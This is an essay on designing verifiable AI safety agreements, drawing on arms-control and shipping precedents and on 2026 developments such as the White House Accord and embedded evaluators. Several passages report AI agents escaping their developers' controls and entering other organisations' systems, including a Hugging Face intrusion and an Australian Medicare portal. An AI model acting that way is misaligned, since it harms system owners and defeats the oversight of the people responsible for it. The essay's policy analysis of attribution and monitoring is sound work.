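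A number doesn't make a clause precise if the words around it are vague. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's rule that it wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The wait begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities".

The wait has a clear length but no clear starting point. Developers go on adjusting a model after pretraining, so training can have several plausible end dates, and the rule as quoted doesn't stop Anthropic from using an unfinished version before the wait begins. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who will check the 14 days, log which jobs use the new model or publish the log.

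Anthropic could fix most of this without changing the number. The wait could begin the day pretraining ends. During the wait, only projects on a list given to METR beforehand could use the model. METR's embedded staff could then compare the list with the access logs.

Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would remain exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would apply only to a much more capable model, and whether a model meets that standard is again a matter of judgment. But if the agency made that judgment, a developer couldn't avoid the wait by deciding that its model was only slightly better.

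A limit also needs an agreed method of measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists disagreed. They argued that the administration overestimated Soviet explosions because it compared their seismic waves with those from tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy. The two governments did not agree on better measurements until 1990. A treaty that limited FLOP would have to define which operations count and how to count them, whether or not outsiders could measure them.

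Some dangers are hard to express as a number. In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the trigger for a pause is "unacceptable risk". National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test the models above it. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its developer paused. This turns a broad standard into something close to a clear rule, because outsiders who disagree about the risk can still check whether an institute has published a finding and, with more difficulty, whether the developer paused.

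The proposal doesn't say which institute decides. As Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute would then often have to halt an American company. China had no official institute when they wrote, only five bodies that did similar work. The proposal also requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does. A developer can therefore continue if an institute can't decide.

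An agreement could require a developer to stop at an agreed stage of training unless a panel of three named institutes, two of them foreign, had published its approval. A state whose company continued without that approval would be in breach, and nobody would have to settle how dangerous the model was.

### Joint and individual duties

Suppose five labs promise to keep their combined training below 10 units a year, and each can see exactly what the others use. Lab A uses 4 units and the other four use 2 each, for a total of 12. Lab A appears responsible, but it can argue that nobody limited it to 2 and that the others could have used less. Better monitoring wouldn't settle the dispute, because the agreement doesn't make any particular lab responsible for the excess.

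The Kyoto Protocol allowed countries to combine their targets while keeping each country responsible for a specific share. The 15 countries then in the European Union promised a joint cut of 8 percent in their greenhouse gas emissions. They also filed a list of national shares, from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal. If the group had missed its total, each country would have been responsible for its own share.

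The White House Accord imposes a joint duty without specifying each signatory's share. The signatories agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If they meet for three years without agreeing on a standard, no single company will have broken its promise. A version with individual duties would require each company to publish its own proposed standard by a set date and vote on the others' proposals.

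### What tankers did and what they carried

The best evidence on what a duty should regulate comes from oil tankers. After unloading, tankers used to rinse their tanks with seawater and fill some of them with more seawater as ballast, then pump the oily mixture overboard before taking on the next cargo. From 1954, governments limited the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea. A version agreed in 1969 set the limit at 60 litres per mile and one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, so a ship built to carry 150,000 tons could discharge 10 tons in all. In 1973 and 1978, governments also agreed to require equipment: segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, and crude oil washing systems, which clean cargo tanks with oil instead of water.

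*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares limits on oil discharges from tankers with requirements to install equipment. Both kinds of rule applied to the same industry, governments and pollution, so a difference in compliance probably came from the design of the rules. Surveys by oil companies from 1972 to 1977 suggested that their own tankers discharged about three times the 1969 limit on average, and other tankers about thirty times. By the end of 1991, 94 percent of tankers built before 1980 and 98 percent of newer ones had the required equipment.

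Judging by cost alone, one would have expected the opposite result. Segregated ballast tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, while keeping waste oil on board at least saved some oil. Mitchell's explanation was that the equipment rules gave those who wanted to enforce them the means to do so. An aircraft might spot an oil slick, but several tankers could have passed that way, and an inspector who identified the right one still had to prove that it had exceeded the limit. Usually only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and few of them did. By contrast, inspectors in any port can see that a particular ship lacks the required tanks, and the port can detain it. Few owners tried to do without the equipment, because shipbuilders, insurers and the societies that certify ships all expected it.

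The figures come from different sources, which weakens the comparison. The discharge surveys also date from before the 1969 limit took legal effect in 1978, although Mitchell found signs that violations remained common afterwards. Having the equipment doesn't prove that a crew used it properly, particularly for crude oil washing. The United States had also threatened to impose its own equipment rules on ships entering its ports, so owners had reason to expect to need the equipment anyway.

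AI is a harder case than oil. Tankers have to enter foreign ports to earn money, whereas a data centre stays in one country and inspectors need permission to visit it. Engineers also knew that separate tanks would keep oil out of the ballast water, but no known device makes AI training safe. A sealed meter would show that a training run was large, but not whether the model was dangerous. Equipment rules are therefore best suited to producing evidence about AI companies' conduct.

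### Records, dates and named officers

Shipping also shows how a duty to keep records can help hold violators accountable for conduct that nobody saw. Engine rooms produce oily waste, and some crews use a "magic pipe" to bypass the equipment that is supposed to clean it and pump it into the sea. American prosecutors generally can't charge a foreign ship with polluting the high seas, but they can charge it with bringing a false record book into an American port. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty to seven felony charges and pay $40 million, after a newly hired engineer reported a magic pipe on one of its ships.

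An AI agreement could use records in the same way. If a company must publish a meter reading every month, a missing reading proves a breach and shows which company committed it, so an accuser doesn't have to find a secret training run. A company planning to cheat would then have to forge its readings, which would involve more employees, any of whom might report it.

The White House Accord commits companies to much less. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. None of the four promises requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised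 some of these steps, so a signatory may be able to comply without changing much.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The quotations in the table are from the White House statement as Reuters reported it.

| Deadline | What the White House announced | What an outsider could prove |
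|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" | A breach, if the company has to name its auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | They agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place | A breach, if a company announces nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
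| 31 January 2027 | Each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance | Nothing, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |

These dates are an improvement because, from 1 January 2027, outsiders will be able to say that a particular signatory is late with its announcement. Nobody could say that about any promise in the original Accord. But the softest wording covers the review of the company's compliance, which is how its directors would learn whether it was keeping the other promises. The order is also odd, since the auditors start work a month before the companies need to have any standards for them to audit against.

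None of the milestones names a person. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly sign a false certificate can go to prison. An AI agreement could require each company to name an officer who signs its reports. The party would still be responsible for the breach, but it would find it harder to claim that nobody at the top knew. The officer would also want to see the evidence before signing.

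### Leaving and changing the rules

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 shows what can happen when parties leave these terms open. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain each made separate announcements, with no common text. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing but might resume if the others continued. They continued, and it resumed that autumn. Meanwhile President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks were due to begin, provided the Soviet Union did not test. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it for the time being.

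The declarations became looser after that. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and three more over the next 14 months. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests among its reasons. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than 50 by the end of the year, a series that must have taken months to prepare.

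The two sides disputed whether the Soviet Union had broken a promise, although nobody doubted who had tested or when. The Soviet Union could say that France was a Western power and that Eisenhower had declared the United States free to test. The Americans could reply that France had never been part of the arrangement, and that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret while still negotiating. The parties also hadn't defined a nuclear test. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out dozens of experiments, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and American officials decided that these weren't tests. A one-page agreement could have named the countries whose tests would end it, set a minimum size for a test and required several months' notice.

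The length of the notice period matters because a party can prepare to leave before it gives notice. Two days' warning gave the Americans no time to respond. Similarly, if a developer could leave a pause on training with a month's notice, it could assemble its chips and data in secret, give notice and start before its rivals were ready. The notice period should be at least as long as these secret preparations would take. But a long notice period makes parties less willing to sign, and a party that feels trapped may cheat instead of leaving.

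Anthropic made a large change to its safety policy, but broke no agreement, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had published both versions. But rivals who had relied on the old pledge had no grounds for complaint, because Anthropic had written the policy alone and could change it without anyone else's consent.

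If the pledge had been part of an agreement requiring six months' notice, Anthropic would have had to keep it until late August. It released Claude Fable 5 during those six months. The replacement is also harder to check, because whether a lead is significant is a matter of judgment. The size of the lead also depends partly on rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic can't see.

Requiring everyone's consent to a change prevents this kind of revision, but it gives each party a veto over improvements. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise in which parties first try to agree unanimously on tighter limits for chemicals it already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting can impose the new limits on all parties. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An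 AI treaty could likewise let a majority lower a compute threshold but require everyone's agreement to raise it. The power to lower it would probably matter most, because better methods make a fixed threshold weaker each year.

### Keeping to the letter

Critics of precise limits can point to cases where countries and companies worked around them. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could build. The major navies soon started building cruisers up to both limits, and the competition moved from battleships to cruisers. Similarly, in October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of one of these chips that exchanged data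 at 400, and the government took a year to tighten the rule.

A company can also meet a reporting requirement while revealing little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic already keeps two documents, one for a California law and one that it treats as its real policy. According to him, outsiders can only notice when companies ignore the spirit of the exercise.

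Even a precise rule that a company provably keeps may set the limit in the wrong place. Häggström thinks the 14 days in Anthropic's waiting rule is far too short. He optimistically assumes that the most important advances will take six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if Anthropic followed the rule perfectly, it would then add only 84 days in total.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a more general defence of vagueness. He compares companies' early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a firm releases to learn from its faults. He argues that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write good rules, and that waiting for research to mature could take decades. He suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their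 commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed.

This is reasonable advice for a company learning to manage its own risks. It's less suitable for a promise that rivals have to rely on, because they can't easily tell whether a company revised the promise because it learned something or because it is backing away from it. Either could explain Anthropic's change in February. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen its 14-day wait over time, but since the company calls the rule an experiment, it could just as easily shorten the wait. Companies could agree on a firm minimum and revise freely above it. For instance, each could lengthen its wait at any time, but none could go below 14 days without the others' consent.

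The letter and spirit of an agreement can also support each other. The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold but lets the European Commission add a model below it if the Commission judges that model to be as capable as those above. The threshold covers most cases without argument, and the Commission's power discourages developers from stopping just below it. Treaties can combine the two in stages. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, which begin with general duties and add detailed protocols later. Two legal scholars they cite recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, so that parties aren't left with only general duties.

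Precise limits also fail in ways that are easy to see. Nvidia's slower chip was clearly legal, and U.S. officials knew what they had to change. If the rule had only forbidden sales of excessively powerful chips, the two sides could have spent that year arguing about whether Nvidia had broken it.

### Rewriting a promise from the Accord

One sentence in the Accord comes close to naming a visible harm: each company's controls are to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories had reason to include it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during testing.

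It isn't clear what would break this promise. It may mean that no such intrusion can happen, or only that each company must have controls meant to prevent one. The word "unintended" weakens it further, because the company knows best what it intended. A version whose breach could be attributed might read as follows.

1. From 1 March 2027, no party's AI agent may enter a computer system that belongs to someone else without the owner's permission.
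2. An agent belongs to the party that started it. Any agent that it creates or recruits belongs to the same party.
3. A party answers for its agents whether or not anyone ordered or foresaw what they did.
4. Each party will keep complete records of its agents' actions for two years. By noon each day it will send the verifier a digital fingerprint of the previous day's records.
5. If an organisation reports an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent, the verifier will inform every party on the same day. Within 72 hours each party will publish a statement that its agents were responsible, that they were not, or that it can't yet tell. An officer whom the party has named in advance will sign the statement.
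6. A party that can't tell will let the verifier search its records.
7. A late, missing or false statement is a breach by the party that owed it, even if its agents had nothing to do with the intrusion.
8. A party may leave 180 days after publishing a notice. It must keep its records for two years after leaving, and it still answers for what its agents did before then.
9. The parties may change this clause only by publishing a new text that all of them have signed.

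The fingerprint in paragraph 4 is a short code calculated from the records. It doesn't reveal what they contain, but it will no longer match if anyone alters them. A company that wanted to hide an intrusion would therefore have to falsify its records within a day, probably before it knew anyone had noticed. The fingerprint can't show that a company left something out from the start, so the verifier would also need to make spot checks.

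If the six companies had signed this clause before July 2026, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the verifier on the 16th, their statements would have been due by the 19th. An alert first led OpenAI's staff to the unusual activity that same day. OpenAI would probably have had to answer that it couldn't tell, and the verifier would have started searching its records. The other companies could have denied responsibility in statements signed by a named officer. OpenAI actually announced on the 21st that the agents were its own, so the clause might have saved only a day or two. It would help most when the responsible company preferred to say nothing.

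The clause would inconvenience innocent companies, since every company would have to search its records after each report. The verifier would have to screen out frivolous reports. The clause also wouldn't cover a customer who used a company's model to attack someone, because the customer would have started the agent. To cover those cases, companies would also have to agree to search their customers' activity, which many customers would resist.

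## What parties must disclose

A duty to disclose can help attribution even when the guilty party wants to hide. The clause above would have required each company to sign a statement within 72 hours of an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent. If the responsible company told the truth, everyone would know whose agent it was. If it lied, a named officer would have signed a false statement that later evidence could contradict. If it filed nothing, everyone could see that its statement was missing.

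California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company's past statements can be used against it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals on the subject that he could accuse it of breaking, but he could cite what it had told the public. His office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped while claiming to run its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI responds in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

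If companies take legal risks only when they make promises, their lawyers will advise them to promise less. In theory, though, observers should treat silence as a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but can't fake it. Suppose ten labs have different safety grades, from 1 to 10. The lab with a 10 publishes its grade. Observers then assume that the silent labs average 5, so every lab with more than 5 publishes too. This lowers the average of the silent labs, which leads more of them to publish, until only the worst lab stays silent.

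Outsiders can't conclude from an AI lab's silence that it is hiding an accident, because it may be protecting a trade secret such as a new training method. A disclosure duty addresses this by stating in advance what a lab may withhold. The main disclosure instruments differ mostly in who must disclose and who receives the information.

| Instrument | Who tells whom | How soon | What they can withhold |
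|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or model report | Company to the public | By a set date, or when it releases a model | Trade secrets and security details |
| Incident report | Company to an authority | Hours or days after discovery | Little from the authority, most of it from the public |
| External audit | Auditor to the company, and sometimes to others | Usually months | Whatever the contract allows |
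| Embedded evaluation | Evaluators to the public | Weeks or months | Passages that the company may redact |
| Whistleblowing | Employee to an authority | At any time | The employee's name |
| Notice between governments | One government to another | Ideally hours | Almost everything from the public |

### Grading the White House pledges of 2023

Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about AI safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which promises the companies had kept. They divided the promises into 30 smaller ones, each in the White House's own words. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept a promise. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately. They agreed on 363, and the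 whole team discussed the rest.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 4. These scores measure published evidence rather than compliance. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another promise may have kept it without publishing evidence.

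| Promise | Result | What a lack of public evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| To report what a model can do | All 16 companies scored | A breach, because the promise was to publish |
| To reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34 percent | Probably a breach, because few people respond to a secret reward |
| To share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies scored | Very little, because the government may have the information |
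| To protect model weights from theft | Average of 17 percent | Very little, because details could help a thief |

The 17 percent figure comes from the paper's summary. The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes can only average 17 percent. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Many companies received full marks because they didn't make models that produce either.

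Of the 30 smaller promises, outsiders could therefore properly grade the seven about public reporting and perhaps the two about rewards. The researchers disagreed about a quarter of the cases, largely, they say, because of ambiguous wording. This suggests that rivals would have disagreed about many more. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, saying what they did to keep each part of it. A company that did so could still lie, but it would have to say whether it had done anything.

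### The Seoul documents

One easily checked promise in the Seoul commitments of 2024 was that signatories would publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework would say which risks they considered unacceptable and how they would avoid them. Twenty companies eventually signed, and in March 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve that had published a framework.

One of the twelve, xAI's draft, applied only to models that the company wasn't yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months but missed that deadline in May. Critics noticed within days because xAI had set the date itself. The company published the final version in August.

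Disputes over reports on particular models were harder to settle. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document for the model on 16 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. The promises include "public transparency" but set no deadline for reports on individual models, and they let companies withhold commercially sensitive information. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in spring 2025 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. In each case the company decided which releases the promises covered.

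### What the laws make public

Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What becomes public | What goes to an authority | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
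| New York | Safety frameworks | Incident reports | 72 hours after establishing that an incident occurred |
| Illinois employment law | Nothing, but employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring | Nothing routinely | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of training data, and sometimes a summary of safety documents | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

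The Illinois rule could expose a company that lied about how it screens applicants, but it reveals nothing about the training of frontier models.

California's law is the most useful for attribution because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must publish its framework, and must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. It may not make a materially false statement about whether it is following the framework. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information it removed, say why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator can then demand the original. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips.

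The public will learn much less about incidents. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without the companies' names. Rivals will learn that a company had an accident but not which one, as with the shared alarm in the three-lab example.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for data on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Whether that was too slow depends on which deadline applied.

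Suppose OpenAI had promised to report intrusions within 72 hours of discovery. Even if it discovered the intrusion on 31 August, its report would have been due on 3 September, and it arrived a week after that. The report would also have missed a five-day limit. Under a 15-day limit, as in California, it would have been late if OpenAI discovered the intrusion before 26 August and on time otherwise. Australia would then need a dated record of the discovery, which is most likely to be in OpenAI's own files.

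None of these deadlines covers the weeks between the intrusion and its discovery, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives a company a reason not to look. An agreement could add a second deadline of, say, 60 days from the intrusion. A company that hadn't noticed the intrusion by then would be in breach for failing to watch its agents. Under that rule, the Medicare report would have been due by 29 August at the latest, so it would have been late whatever OpenAI knew. The rule would sometimes punish a company for an intrusion that was very hard to spot, but the company chose to run the agent.

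An agreement also has to say who receives the report. Under California's law, a company notifies an office in California, not the government whose system its agent entered. The company may not have to notify anyone, because the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It might not cover an agent that read some health data and hurt nobody. A treaty could avoid both gaps by requiring notice to the system's owner and the owner's government after any unauthorised entry.

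### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Companies can only report incidents they have noticed. Auditors and evaluators are supposed to find the rest, including anything a company has hidden. The White House Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after years of false accounts.

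Anthropic has proposed a law that would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developers they evaluate. The law would also set up a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, as experts complained to Reuters.

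An embedded evaluator sees more than a visiting auditor because it stays inside the company and can follow up on what it finds. METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Their access should be enough to show whether Anthropic follows its safety rules, but it may not show how much a secret design change contributed to a new model.

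Public attribution depends as much on what evaluators may publish as on what they see. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its permission to publish. On the upper two, Anthropic can only redact certain passages, and evaluators can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. METR is on the highest level. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version left out, and tried to mark every conclusion that relied on private evidence so that readers could see how much they were taking on trust (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

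In OpenAI's first trial, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring of AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and not to reveal where it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If OpenAI had removed evidence of a breach, readers of the summary wouldn't have known.

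The November agreements are better in this respect. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Zvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

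That last term is useful because it tells readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can still keep the fact itself out of the report, so readers won't know whether it was damaging.

Critics object more to how much control OpenAI has over the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams, and that it said in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In an agreement between rivals, the company under suspicion shouldn't decide who investigates it, even though evaluators working inside the company could carry its secrets to a competitor. The other parties could choose from a list of qualified evaluators, and the company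 could reject one or two names without giving a reason.

### Employees who report a breach

Staff usually know about a breach before any evaluator does, but they need protection and sometimes money to report it. A court later awarded $1 million to the engineer who reported the magic pipe on the Princess cruise ship. Departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition in May 2024, after journalists revealed it.

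California's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. A data centre technician who noticed a secret training run might not be covered, although technicians may be the first to see one. An AI agreement should protect anyone who works for a party or its contractors.

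Legal protection doesn't make up for the money an employee could lose by reporting a breach. If an employee holds $5 million of shares in a lab, and proof of a breach would cut their price by 40 percent, even an anonymous report that proved it would cost the employee $2 million. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a global system of rewards for people who expose secret data centres or deceptive tests. He models it on the American financial regulator's payments to informants, but warns that a careless scheme could tempt people to leak valuable secrets or stage the violations they report. Paying only after a verifier has confirmed the breach, and only for evidence sent to that verifier, would reduce both problems.

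OpenAI's new evaluation programme makes it harder for employees to confide in the evaluators. According to NPR, if someone who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But an employee who suspects the company of hiding something is unlikely to want the company to be told before they speak to the evaluators.

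Government employees take a greater risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison. A treaty can forbid states to punish people who report to its inspectors, but a government that is secretly breaking the treaty may also ignore that clause.

### The US-China incident channel

Governments may also need to tell each other about incidents, because an unexplained intrusion can look like an attack. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power network, Washington would want to convince Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do so.

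The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could help, but they published very few details. The White House didn't define its trigger, give a starting date or say what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but his call doesn't settle any of these points.

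Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

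The choice of trigger would make a large difference to what governments must report. If an agent copied data from a Chinese health portal and did no other damage, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's is easier to judge, because investigators can usually establish whether an agent had permission, while the two governments could argue for weeks about how serious the harm was. But Triolo's trigger would probably produce more notices, and officials might start to ignore them.

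Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government could honestly say it hadn't known. The domestic deadline would also have to be shorter than the international one. If companies have 15 days to tell their government about an incident, that government can't promise to tell another within 24 hours of the discovery.

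Bessent has said only that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. A right to send a warning is useful in a crisis, but silence would count as a breach only if the two governments accepted a duty to warn.

States accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told neighbouring countries nothing. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and that evening the Soviet government admitted the accident. A convention adopted that September requires states to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident if a release of radiation may cross a border and threaten their safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. If the convention had been in force in April, the two days of silence would have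 been a breach, and anyone could have proved it by comparing the dates of the explosion and the admission.

A similar text on AI could require each government to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent started in its territory, or by one of its companies, had entered a computer system in the other country without permission. The notice would identify the company, the system and the time of entry. However, both governments hack each other on purpose, probably with AI, and neither would report those operations. They could exempt intelligence operations from the duty, but a government could then call any embarrassing incident an intelligence operation, though it would at least be accepting responsibility for the intrusion.

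### When inspectors learn too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such secrecy in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but that monitoring can also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit. When the least monitoring that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely allow, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

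Their main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to search the country for banned weapons, but Saddam Hussein's government feared that the inspections would also reveal how to attack it. The fear was reasonable. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some bases of the forces that protected him, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces.

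In the payoff table for labs A and B, each lab gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, so an agreement is worth 2 points to each. Suppose the inspectors' access, m, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and their chance of proving a breach is also m. If others respond to a proven breach by taking 4 points from the cheat, the expected penalty is 4m, so m must be above 0.25 for the penalty to outweigh the 1 point gained by cheating.

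Suppose complete access would leak secrets worth 5 points, and partial access proportionally fewer. Signing is worthwhile only if 5m is less than 2, so m must be below 0.4. Any level between 0.25 and 0.4 satisfies both conditions. But if the secrets are worth 10 points, m must be below 0.2, so no level satisfies both.

Disclosure is difficult for AI developers because much of the evidence about a training run would also help a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercial sensitivity as one reason to show information about compute and training to evaluators but not the public. Trump made a similar point about China in September, saying he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

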